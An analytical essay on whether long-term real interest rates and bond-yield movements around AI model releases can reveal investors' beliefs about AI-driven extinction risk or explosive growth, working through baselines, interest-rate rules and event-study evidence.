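Suppose one person puts the annual hazard of extinction at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, or roughly 10% and 1% over a decade. Because they agree on the baseline, the real yields they predict differ by 0.9 percentage points. How far should one observed yield move someone who considers both estimates equally likely?

Statisticians answer with the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Let *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ be the two predictions, *d* the distance between them and *σ* the standard deviation of the baseline. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the natural logarithm of the ratio is

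[(*S* − *μ*₀)² − (*S* − *μ*₁)²] / (2*σ*²)

If *μ*₁ is the correct prediction, the first square averages *σ*² + *d*² and the second averages *σ*². The expected log likelihood ratio is therefore

*d*² / (2*σ*²)

With *d* at 0.9 and *σ* at 1, the expected evidence is 0.81/2, or about 0.4. Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, a typical reading moves even odds to 3 to 2. If *σ* is 0.25 points, the expected evidence is about 6.5 and the odds become roughly 650 to 1. Halving the uncertainty about the baseline quadruples the expected evidence.

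These are averages, so a single reading can mislead. With a standard deviation of one point, the yield is closer to the wrong prediction 33% of the time, compared with 4% when the standard deviation is 0.25 points.

Averaging more readings reduces their noise but not the error in the baseline they share. If the noise in each reading is independent, averaging a hundred of them reduces its standard deviation to a tenth. But with one point of uncertainty about the baseline and half a point of noise in each reading, the total uncertainty falls only from 1.12 points with one reading to 1.00 with a hundred.

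One way to estimate a realistic standard deviation for the baseline is to forecast each year's 30-year real rate as the average of the previous three years, then measure the errors. From 2013 to 2019 the typical error (the root mean square) was only 0.14 percentage points. An analyst who relied on that record at the end of 2019 would have calculated an expected log likelihood ratio of about 20, enough for odds of several hundred million to one. From 2020 to 2025 the typical error was 1.1 points, and the same calculation gives 0.33. The forecast was a point too high in 2020 and more than one and a half points too low in 2023. The uncertainty about a baseline therefore changes over time, and a quiet period makes it look much too small.

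### The 2026 rise in long-term yields

The 30-year US Treasury bond yielded 4.63% before inflation on 27 February 2026, the last trading day before the war with Iran. On 19 May the yield touched 5.2%, its highest since 2007 (The Business Times, *US 30-year yield hits highest since 2007 as sell-off deepens*). It passed that peak in August and reached 5.66% on 5 October (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%*, 2026). By 3 December it had fallen to 5.40% (Durva More, *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%*, 2026).

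May looks less dramatic in the official real rates. Between February and May, the monthly average of the 30-year real rate rose by 0.21 points. It had moved by at least that much, up or down, in 84 of the previous 192 three-month spans, although monthly averages smooth out the single-day peaks that make headlines. A bigger increase followed over the summer, when the ten-year real rate rose from 2.04% in May to 2.64% in September. The comparison with 2002 in The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) is harder to check, because the Treasury published no 30-year rate between February 2002 and February 2006.

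Real yields accounted for most of the increase in US Treasury yields. The Irish Times reports that the link between oil prices and Treasury yields had become the tightest since 1990, but investors' expectations for inflation five to ten years ahead were about 2.2% in late May, roughly the same as in December, according to Mint's *Strategists Warn Yields to Stay High Even If Iran War Ends*. Jonathan Hill, an inflation strategist at Barclays, considers this pattern consistent with an AI investment boom that raises the demand for capital now and may ease inflation later, as BNN Bloomberg's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports.

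Karoui disagrees. The ten-year yield rose by 0.51 percentage points between 27 February and late May, and a model from the San Francisco Fed attributes 0.38 of those points to expected short-term interest rates and only 0.13 to the term premium, where pressure from AI borrowing should appear. This is decent evidence that a glut of AI bonds was not the main cause. It is weaker evidence against AI's overall role, since investors might expect higher rates partly because AI spending is heating up the economy. The Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, has named the AI investment boom as a major source of price pressure, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*.

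Economists at the Dallas Fed had described the borrowing channel in February, before the rise. Most bank bonds add little interest-rate risk to the market, because banks usually swap their fixed payments for floating ones. Companies that build data centres prefer to keep fixed rates for decades, so investors absorb the risk. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls calculated in *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates* that AI companies' bonds could add as much of this risk in 2026 as $360 billion of ten-year bonds, about an eighth of what the Treasury supplies. By June, Ramaswamy's estimate had risen to 15%.

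These figures measure the supply of risk but not how much it raised yields. De Vere and colleagues looked for signs of that effect in the relationship between long-term yields, swap rates and the term premium. Two measures of the term premium fitted their prediction and a third did not. They also warn that AI borrowing could weaken relationships that held while the Treasury supplied most of the risk. A baseline from a model fitted to those years would then be less reliable.

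Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise to AI, Financial Express reports. They assigned roughly 70% of that to hopes of faster growth and 25% to corporate borrowing. If the estimate applied to the whole rise from February to October, about one percentage point, AI would account for 0.2 points and AI borrowing for 0.05. An analyst who mistook those 0.2 points for fear of extinction would infer a 6% chance of extinction within 30 years, even though ING attributed most of the AI effect to hopes of faster growth.

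Robin Brooks, an economist who writes about government debt, blames budget deficits rather than AI for pushing up long-term yields. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, August 2026) bases this on US data about saving and investment. A sell-off in AI shares in early November then offered a kind of natural experiment, because long-term yields should have fallen along with the shares if AI had been pushing them up. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) shows that two-year and ten-year yields did fall, but the rate investors expected for the decade after those ten years did not. A reader objected that a drop in share prices has little effect on AI companies' borrowing, and I think most bond traders would agree that a week is too short for those companies to change their plans. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against the view that hopes for AI-driven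 growth raised yields than against the view that AI companies' borrowing did.

Some of the movement was probably noise. The Irish Times reports that hedge funds and other large investors had to sell long-term bonds to limit their losses, which drove yields higher still. The pressure from AI debt may also change again. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that hyperscalers' bonds compete less directly with Treasuries as investors demand higher premiums on them. An estimate of AI's effect on yields that was correct in May might therefore not hold in December.

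### Why averages and break tests react too late

A rolling window averages the most recent months of data and moves forward as new data arrive. If the baseline jumps by one point, a three-year window will have moved by only 3/36 of a point three months later, and the analyst will mistake the remaining 0.92 points for AI risk. A shorter window adapts faster, but it also absorbs AI risk into the baseline sooner. If investors have feared extinction for two years, a one-year average already includes that fear, so subtracting the average removes the risk the analyst is trying to measure.

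The table shows the extinction hazard each baseline would imply if that hazard explained the entire gap between the baseline and the 30-year real rate of 2.73% in May 2026.

| Baseline | Normal real rate | Excess, in points | Implied probability over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years before ChatGPT | 0.71% | 2.02 | 46% |
| Previous ten years | 1.10% | 1.63 | 39% |
| Previous five years | 1.58% | 1.15 | 29% |
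| Previous three years | 2.28% | 0.45 | 13% |
| Previous year | 2.57% | 0.16 | 5% |
| Trend of 2023–25, extended | 2.82% | −0.09 | none |

Statistical tests can sometimes show that a baseline has shifted. The Chow test checks whether using separate averages before and after a suspected date, instead of one average for the whole period, reduces the errors by more than chance would. If the date is unknown, the analyst repeats the test for every possible date and applies a stricter threshold to the largest result.

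Both versions need a reasonable number of observations after the break. When the date is unknown, analysts commonly exclude the first and last 15% of the sample. The 30-year real rate has 196 monthly values up to May 2026, so this rule excludes the last 29 and the test cannot detect any break after December 2023. A break in March 2026 would become testable around the start of 2029.

Even 29 months contain less information than they seem to, because a high yield one month is usually followed by a high yield the next. If 95% of each month's deviation from the average carries over to the next month, 120 monthly values estimate the average about as precisely as three independent values would (120 × 0.05/1.95 ≈ 3). A test that treats the months as independent will therefore find many false breaks. A test that correctly dated a break to March 2026 would still not show whether the war, AI borrowing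 or fear of AI had caused it.

### Reporting a range

An analyst who cannot test for a recent break has no statistical grounds for choosing one row of the table over another. The result for May 2026 is therefore a range, from zero to about 2% a year, or from zero to 46% over 30 years. A conventional margin of error around a single row would be far too narrow. In the year before May, the monthly rate typically differed from its average by only 0.07 points, so an interval based on that variation would rule out the five-year baseline, which is a point lower.

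The upper end could also be too low. Fear of a survivable disaster pushes safe yields down, and the extra saving that PIMCO describes might do the same, so the true baseline could be lower than any of these averages.

Negative results belong in the range too. In August 2020 the 30-year real rate was −0.35%, and subtracting the 2017–19 average of 0.91% would have given a hazard of −1.3% a year. A probability can't be negative, so this result suggests a problem with the baseline. Analysts bias their estimates upwards if they replace such results with zero. If the true hazard is zero and the baseline is uncertain by one percentage point, they will report an average of 0.4% a year, which compounds to 11% over 30 years.

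Stating which baseline a conclusion requires also helps readers evaluate it. Inferring a hazard of 1% a year from the May 2026 yield requires assuming that the normal real rate was 1.73%. The actual rate last passed that level in the summer of 2023, so readers can judge whether rates that summer were normal.

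## Reading the level of long-term interest rates

An analyst who distrusts averages of past yields can instead calculate the normal real rate from people's reasons for saving. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this calculation to AI in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and argued that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

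Their academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023, revised again in June 2026), considers two extreme cases. If AI is aligned, acting in line with human values, world output grows by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times as fast as now. If AI is unaligned, humanity goes extinct. Both prospects discourage saving. People who expect to be far richer in ten years want to spend some of that wealth now, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save. Fewer people then want to lend and more want to borrow, so real interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend.

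### The interest-rate rule

Suppose someone can either spend a dollar today or lend it for a year at the real rate *r*. The lender values the repayment less because it comes later, by a fraction *ρ* that measures impatience. There is also a chance *h*, the annual extinction hazard, that nobody will be alive to collect it. Finally, if consumption grows at rate *g*, an extra dollar next year is worth only (1 + *g*)^(−*γ*) as much as one today, where *γ* is risk aversion. The person is indifferent between spending and lending when

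(1 + *r*)(1 − *ρ*)(1 − *h*)(1 + *g*)^(−*γ*) = 1

For small values this is approximately *r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *h*. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, because bad outcomes raise the value of a dollar more than equally good ones reduce it. With *γ* at 2, a 10% fall in consumption makes a dollar worth 23% more, whereas a 10% rise makes it worth only 17% less. If *v* is the variance of growth, the full rule is

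*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *h* − ½*γ*²*v*

The last term hardly matters for ordinary year-to-year variation in growth. If growth typically varies by 2 percentage points and *γ* is 2, the term is ½ × 4 × 0.02², or 0.08 points. But an error in the expected average growth rate over 30 years accumulates in the same direction every year, so an uncertainty of 2 points about that average lowers the 30-year rate by 30 × 0.08, or 2.4 points. This calculation assumes that disappointing growth is as likely as a boom. Uncertainty about the size of a good outcome has much less effect.

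Chow and colleagues illustrate the rule with *γ* at 1 and impatience at 1%. Growth of 1% then gives a real rate of 2%, close to what rich countries pay, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

The 31% applies only if people are certain of the boom. If investors instead see a 20% chance that growth will jump from 1% to 30% fifteen years from now and stay there, the yield on a bond that pays out in 30 years rises by only 0.7 percentage points. In the boom, consumption 30 years from now would be 44 times as high as without it, so a dollar would be worth about a forty-fourth as much and the bond would lose nearly all its value. A 20% chance of that loss lowers the bond's price today by about 20%, which is spread over 30 years of yield. A 50% chance would raise the yield by 2.2 points.

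A 20% chance of extinction within 30 years would also raise the yield by 0.7 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi describe the limiting case, a "post-scarcity" economy in which everyone can consume as much as they want. A bond payment would be worth nothing in that economy or after extinction, so the level of interest rates cannot show which of the two outcomes investors expect.

### Evidence that rates follow growth and survival

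The rule is useful only if real rates rise when people expect more growth. Many earlier studies estimated real rates by subtracting a statistical inflation forecast from ordinary bond yields. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, from 14 countries. For a sample of up to 89 countries, they subtracted professional forecasters' inflation expectations from ordinary yields. They also removed an estimate of default risk, then compared ten-year real rates with forecasters' expectations of growth over the same ten years.

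When forecasters expected one percentage point more GDP growth, the real rate on inflation-linked bonds was 0.60 points higher. In the larger sample, the difference was only 0.19 points. Chow and colleagues trusted changes over time within countries more, and these gave estimates between about 0.2 and 1, averaging 0.53. All the estimates were positive, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates.

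They also found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada preceded faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. By their rough calculation, which they warn against taking seriously, the US rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 would predict growth of 2.6% a year for the next decade. This evidence is thin because the US data begin in 1999, so by 2022 they covered barely one 20-year period, and because none of the four countries has come close to growth of 30%.

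Andrews and Farboodi note that other economists have found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. Many of those economists used shorter-term rates, for which causation can run the other way, because growth slows when a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation. That is a good reason to use long-term bonds. Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version again finds that real rates rise with both expected and actual growth. This is still a correlation, and the 2023 version's planned test of causation, based on patent announcements, was unfinished.

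The evidence on how extinction risk would affect saving comes from individuals whose own expected lifespan changed. After a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and invested more in education. Huntington's disease shortens life expectancy to about 60, and people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both results support the idea that a shorter expected life weakens the motive to save. But these people expected the world to continue after their deaths, and many had families to provide for, so they may have responded differently from people who expect extinction.

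Fear of nuclear war is a closer comparison, although many people might survive such a war and need their savings. Chow and colleagues report that among 19 rich countries in the 1980s, national saving was lower where people feared nuclear war more. They say US data show the opposite, but they may have reversed the US result, since one of the studies they cite, by Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod, is titled *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*.

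### From a yield to a hazard

Leaving out uncertainty and solving the rule for the hazard gives

*h* = *r* − *ρ* − *γg*

With a real rate of 2.7%, impatience of 0.5%, risk aversion of 2 and consumption growth of 1%, the implied hazard is 2.7 − 0.5 − (2 × 1), or 0.2% a year. If growth is 1.3% instead, the hazard is −0.4%, which is impossible. The sign of the result therefore changes with a difference of 0.3 percentage points in growth, and nobody can forecast 30 years of consumption growth that precisely.

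If growth is 1%, the 30-year real rate of 2.73% from May 2026 implies a hazard of 0.23% a year, or about 7% over 30 years. By 3 December the nominal 30-year yield was 5.40%. If expected inflation was still about 2.2%, as it was in the spring, the real rate was roughly 3.2%. Attributing the whole increase in the real rate to extinction risk would then raise the implied hazard to 0.7% a year, or 19% over 30 years.

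The choice of *γ* matters even more than growth. The table uses the May yield and keeps impatience at 0.5%. Its first row replaces *γ* with 0.53, the average effect of growth that Chow and colleagues found.

| Effect of one point of growth on the rate | Hazard if growth is 1% | Hazard if growth is 1.3% | Hazard if growth is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 points | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1 point | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
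| 2 points | 0.2% | −0.4% | −1.8% |

A hazard of 1.7% a year would mean a 40% chance of extinction within 30 years. Few people would believe that bond investors are so pessimistic. A more ordinary explanation for the low estimate is that errors in measuring expected growth push its estimated effect towards zero. But an analyst who raises the estimate to correct for this has no obvious way to decide how far to raise it.

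Impatience causes a different problem, because *ρ* and *h* appear in the rule only as a sum. Impatience of 0.2% with a hazard of 0.5% produces the same interest rate as impatience of 0.6% with a hazard of 0.1%. If both stay constant over time, the two combinations give the same rate at each maturity, so yield data cannot separate impatience from hazard. Economists often choose the value of impatience that best fits past interest rates, so that value already includes any extinction risk investors feared at the time, such as the risk from nuclear war.

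Ordinary mortality makes the inference harder, because the rule's logic also applies to anyone who doesn't want to leave money to heirs. Such a person, with a 1% chance of dying each year, discounts the future by an extra percentage point even if AI is harmless. The effect on the market rate depends on how many savers care about their descendants, which nobody knows precisely.

Comparing two maturities at least removes their shared impatience. In May 2026 the ten-year real rate was 2.04% and the 30-year rate was 2.73%, which implies a rate of about (30 × 2.73 − 10 × 2.04)/20, or 3.1%, for the last twenty of the thirty years. If extinction risk alone explained the one-point gap between the first ten years and the last twenty, investors would have to expect the annual hazard from AI to be one point higher after 2036 than before. If *γ* is 2, expecting annual growth to be half a point higher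 after 2036 would have the same effect. The usual term premium on long loans is a simpler explanation than either.

### Disasters that people survive

The definitions of Chow and colleagues leave out partial disasters, which lower the safe rate instead of raising it. If such a disaster has an annual probability *q* and leaves a fraction *c* of normal consumption, the rate changes by about

−*q* × (*c*^(−*γ*) − 1)

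With *γ* at 2, a dollar is worth 2.78 times as much after a 40% fall in consumption. A 1% annual chance of such a fall therefore lowers the safe rate by 0.01 × 1.78, or about 1.8 percentage points. An extinction hazard of 1.8% a year would raise the rate by the same amount. The two effects would cancel out, so the yield would look normal even if investors put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 42%.

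The offset depends heavily on the size of the fall. At the same annual probability, a 20% fall lowers the rate by 0.6 points and a 60% fall lowers it by 5.3 points. The offset also depends on whether the government honours its debts. If bonds lose 30% of their real value in the disaster, the effect of the 40% fall shrinks to 0.9 points, and if they lose 64%, it disappears.

An engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI could cause either kind of catastrophe, killing everyone or leaving survivors in a poorer world. Suppose a catastrophe either causes extinction or cuts consumption by 40%. Fear of it raises the safe rate only if the chance that it causes extinction is above 64%, since 0.64 is about 0.36 × 1.78. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe would probably leave survivors should expect growing fear of one to push long-term real rates down.

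### Would people really stop saving?

The lack of any visible rush to spend is weak evidence against the theory, though it is often raised as an objection. People who fear a catastrophe keep their savings because they would be ruined if they spent them and it never came. The rule already accounts for this. A person who sees a 1% chance of extinction next year has a 99% chance of needing the money, and so values next year's money only 1% less. Total spending need not rise either. Every loan needs a lender, so not everyone can borrow at once. If total consumption cannot change, the interest rate rises until people are willing to save as much as before.

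It is harder to be sure that enough investors act on such fears. Chow and colleagues reply that consumers can be short-sighted as long as investors in financial markets look ahead. This reply works better for growth than for extinction. A fund that expects a boom can bet that long-term bond prices will fall by selling the bonds short, then collect its profit when the boom arrives. A fund that expects extinction can profit only if other investors come to share its fear in time. If they did, and the real yield rose by one percentage point, the price of a bond that pays out in 30 years would fall by about 25%, giving the fund a large profit. But if no other investors change their minds, the fund will keep paying to hold its position until extinction. Market prices could therefore understate extinction risk for years without there being an easy way to profit from the error.

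Faster growth need not raise interest rates if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, because a boom that enriches all of them leaves an extra dollar as valuable as before. A constant supply of new goods could have the same effect by always giving people something new to buy. Similarly, Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing".

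Chow and colleagues point out that extinction risk still raises rates in all of these models. That makes the inversion more sensitive to the exceptions. If growth had no effect on rates, the May yield would imply a hazard of 2.73 − 0.5, or 2.2% a year, unless the analyst also assumed greater impatience.

### Whose consumption grows

The rule treats everyone as an average consumer, but AI could make some people much richer and others poorer. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models of this possibility, and they give opposite results.

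When AI replaces human labour, the wages that workers used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that each household's share of this income depends on how much capital it owns when transformative AI arrives. Households therefore compete to accumulate capital beforehand. Because they all save more, none gets ahead, but any household that stopped would end up with a smaller share.

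Heavy saving would normally lower interest rates. In Maresca's model, however, only capital gives its owner a claim on future AI income, so a household that lends its money must be compensated for giving up that claim. As capital accumulates, its return falls, while the interest rate on bonds rises sharply. Maresca calculated the initial rates using two sets of beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive, one from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the other from the forecasting site Metaculus.

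| Beliefs about arrival | Does AI income depend on wealth? | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra | Yes, in proportion | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | No | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus | Yes, in proportion | 16.3% | 12.5% |

Without AI, the rate in this model would be 2.8%. Even when wealth makes no difference, expectations of growth alone add roughly three to four percentage points to the 30-year rate, while the one-year rate barely moves. Long-term bonds are therefore the better place to look for such expectations. The larger numbers are less reliable because they assume growth of 30% a year after AI arrives, and households initially save about 80% of output, which Maresca concedes is extreme.

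Although nobody in this model expects extinction, an analyst who observed a 30-year real rate of 12.2% and assumed growth of 1% and a *γ* of 2 would infer an extinction hazard of almost 10% a year.

Unlike the first, Maresca's second model assumes that workers rely on their wages and cannot invest in risky assets. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports that growth in this model rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe rate falls to near zero and the extra return on shares widens from 6% to over 20%. Workers save in what a passage quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* calls "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", and their savings push down the safe rate. The owners of AI become much richer, but their saving does not determine that rate.

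In the rule, *g* should be the expected consumption growth of the people who set safe bond prices. If they expect to become 1% poorer each year while the economy booms, the real rate without any extinction risk is 0.5 − 2, or −1.5%. A yield of 2.73% would then imply a hazard of 4.2% a year, compared with 0.2% if they expected to become 1% richer each year. An analyst cannot determine which figure to use from economy-wide growth forecasts.

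Rates could also fall if gains are concentrated among the rich. Andrews and Farboodi cite the economist Ricardo Caballero's model of an AI boom, in which wealthy households save a larger share of their gains and drive interest rates down.

Maresca's models differ mainly in whether ordinary savers can buy the assets that will benefit from AI. When savers expect transformative AI, they demand much higher interest on bonds if they can buy those assets, but crowd into bonds and accept almost no interest if they can't. Real households fall in between, since many own some shares through pension funds but depend mostly on wages. According to Blockworks, Maresca says that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That range, from about zero to 16%, easily includes a real rate of 2.7%.

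### What a real rate near 3% can rule out

Halperin nevertheless thinks real rates are informative about the most extreme expectations. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in March, he put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He said rates would be much higher if investors were confident of 30% growth at any time in the next 20 or 30 years. In his view, rates have not risen that far because investors do not share the beliefs common among AI developers in San Francisco, who are staking tens of billions of dollars on another industrial revolution.

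Halperin attributed most of the rise in rates since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He thought borrowing for data centres was probably pushing rates up too. In the Minneapolis Fed article *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Horwich (2026) agrees about data centres but finds that lower housing investment is offsetting their effect for now.

Investors might also expect fast growth without much confidence in it. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer high expected growth from the spending of large technology companies. They also infer uncertainty that Andrews and Farboodi describe as large. Expected growth and uncertainty have opposite effects on interest rates. With *γ* at 2, an uncertainty of 2 percentage points about average growth over 30 years would cancel the effect of a 1.2-point increase in expected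 growth on the 30-year rate.

Even Halperin said that growth of 5% a year, though astounding, would be hard to read from interest rates. How visible it would be depends on *γ*. If *γ* were 2, raising growth from 2% to 5% would add six points to the real rate, which would be easy to see. Based on the average effect that he and his co-authors estimated, it would add only 1.6 points, less than rates rose during 2022.

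The same difficulty affects small probabilities of extreme outcomes. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses interest rates and asset prices to argue that investors see little chance of artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most human work, by 2043. But a 10% chance of either explosive growth or extinction within 20 years would add at most 0.5 percentage points to the 20-year real rate, and a 1% chance about 0.05 points. If the baseline is uncertain by a percentage point, an analyst could hardly distinguish the two. Even an extinction hazard of 1% a year would raise the 30-year rate by less than the 1.6 points from growth that Halperin considers hard to detect.

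## Reading bond price changes around AI releases

Many of the things that make the level of interest rates hard to interpret hardly change within a month. People do not become noticeably more impatient, and the population does not get much older. An analyst can therefore avoid them by measuring how far yields move when news about AI arrives. Writing the general equation once for a date before the news and once for a date after it, and subtracting, gives

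Δ*S* = Δ*B* + Δ(*p* · *L* · *m*) + Δ*ε*

where Δ stands for the change between the two dates. It no longer matters whether the normal real rate is 0.7% or 2.2%. The analyst only has to assume that the baseline moves in the same way around AI news as at other times, which is a much weaker assumption. Even a drifting baseline does little damage. The 30-year real rate rose by 0.36 points a year between 2023 and 2025, but that is only 0.04 points in thirty trading days, and a comparison with ordinary dates removes even this.

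Noise becomes the main problem instead. Figures in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) imply that the ten-year yield typically moves by about 6 basis points a day (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Over thirty trading days, these moves typically produce a net change of about 33 basis points, enough to hide the effect of almost any single release. Averaging over thirty separate releases reduces the noise to about 6 basis points. That is much smaller than the uncertainty of a full percentage point about the level, but the signal is smaller too, because one release changes investors' beliefs only a little.

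### Thirty releases

Andrews and Farboodi applied this method to 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model. In the July 2026 version, they measured yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, and again with 30 days on either side. These long windows allow for leaks before a release and slow reactions after it. The evaluation group METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. As an example of a slow reaction, Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a week before the crash in Nvidia's shares that commentators blamed on it.

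More than half of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, so many windows overlap. To separate the releases' effects, Andrews and Farboodi treated each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of every release whose window includes that day.

Yields fell around the releases, by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before a release and was still there six weeks after it. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell.

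Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of placebo dates to find out how often chance alone would produce such a decline. Each set consisted of random trading days, with as many in each calendar year as there were real releases. This permutation test assumes that companies time their releases at random within a year. A second test keeps the real dates and shifts the yield data relative to them by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It allows for companies that hurry to answer a rival's release, but it assumes that yields behave the same way throughout the period. Only 22 of the releases have enough later data for this second test.

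The table gives the resulting p-values, each the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect. Testing many bonds makes it more likely that at least one result looks extreme by chance, so each p-value includes a correction for the number of maturities.

| Releases | 15 days, placebo dates | 15 days, time shift | 30 days, placebo dates | 30 days, time shift |
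|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

Only one of the four p-values for all releases is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Doubling the smaller p-value from each method gives a single p-value for both windows, which is 0.08 with placebo dates and 0.16 with the time shift. The evidence that yields respond to AI releases in general is therefore suggestive but not strong.

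Random placebo dates would mislead if companies tended to release models when yields were falling for other reasons. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also drew placebo dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, technology conferences and Treasury auctions. The yield declines around the "faster" releases remained unusual at long maturities. Dropping any one release made little difference, which is reassuring because Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Dropping some sets of two or three releases made the result statistically insignificant.

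*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the first version of the study, reported an unexpected pattern. Yields did not move further than usual around releases, but they moved down more consistently. The lack of unusually large movements in both directions is only limited evidence that releases contained little news about AI, because a steady fall would barely change the average size of the movements. Suppose that thirty-day changes in yields normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 33 basis points. Adding a steady fall of 12 basis points would increase the average size of the change only from about 26 to 28 basis points, a difference too small to detect with 15 releases.

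### Three days or three weeks

Christensen and Rudebusch prefer three-day windows, arguing that unrelated news contaminates longer ones and that investors with money at stake have good reason to react quickly. They also corrected the date of one Google release by seven weeks. In their windows around 26 releases up to September 2025, the ten-year yield fell by an average of 1.32 basis points a day. Over 75 days this adds up to about one percentage point, although the fall is significant only at the 10% level. The direction of the effect therefore doesn't depend on using long windows.

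In the same data, however, the ten-year yield also fell by about one basis point a day around Federal Reserve meetings, even though it rose by more than two percentage points over the whole period. Most of the increase happened outside both sets of windows, for reasons that Christensen and Rudebusch could not identify. News about government deficits explained only about a fifth of the rise in their estimates of the long-run real rate.

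Price changes around releases can also miss much of AI's effect on yields, because companies that borrow to build data centres don't time their bond issues to releases.

### Good news and bad news about progress

A release can also disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases using a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will arrive. They labelled a release "faster" if the median forecast moved closer to the present over the 15 trading days on either side, and "slower" if it moved further away. Metaculus forecasters risk no money, so their revisions are only a rough guide to what investors learned.

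Almost all of the decline in yields occurred around the 17 faster releases. In the shorter window, yields also fell more when forecasts moved forward more. For ten-year inflation-linked bonds, the rank correlation between the two changes was 0.61, where 1 means the two rankings of the releases are identical. In the longer window, the correlation fell to 0.22 and was not statistically significant.

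This split is the best evidence that AI contributed to the decline, because an unrelated cause would have to coincide with good news about AI in particular. Disappointing news should then have raised yields, but it didn't. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the slower releases were not really disappointing. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around faster releases and 0.5 points around slower ones. Nearly all of that evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast later passed 95% and had little room to rise. Björkegren, using a different list of releases, found no meaningful difference in yields between releases that brought forecasts forward and those that pushed them back.

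### From a fall in yields to a change in beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi convert the decline into beliefs with a version of the interest-rate rule. They apply it to forward rates, the rates that investors can lock in today for loans that start in the future, in this case in ten years. They assume that AI's long-run effect on growth will have begun by then. If such a loan lasts *n* years, its rate changes by

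Δ*f* = *γ* · Δ*g* + Δ*h* − ½*γ*² · *n* · Δ*v*

where *g* is expected growth and *v* is the variance of investors' beliefs about it. The hazard *h* here includes the arrival of a post-scarcity economy as well as extinction. Impatience drops out because it doesn't change between the two dates.

Only the last term depends on the length of the loan. If releases made investors less certain about growth, rates on ten-year loans would fall more than rates on one-year loans. Andrews and Farboodi found almost no such difference, so they attribute the decline to the other two terms. Compared with other dates, the forward rate fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points per release. With *γ* at 2, this means

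2 · Δ*g* + Δ*h* = −0.098

The fall in yields could reflect a drop of 0.049 points a year in expected growth alone, or a drop of 0.098 points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome (the hazard) alone. Many combinations of the two fit equally well, because there is one equation and two unknowns. For example, expected growth could have fallen by 0.1 points while the hazard rose by 0.102 points, so falling yields are compatible with a growing fear of extinction.

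The fall in the hazard per release, multiplied by 30 releases, is 2.93 percentage points. A probability cannot fall below zero, so on this reading investors must have put the annual hazard at 2.93% or more before the first release. An annual hazard of 2.93% would mean a 45% chance of extinction or unlimited abundance over twenty years.

The level of interest rates makes this hard to believe. In October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the 30-year real rate was 1.71%. Subtracting a hazard of 2.93% and impatience of 0.5% from that rate leaves −1.72%. With *γ* at 2, investors would have had to expect consumption to shrink by almost 0.9% a year for decades.

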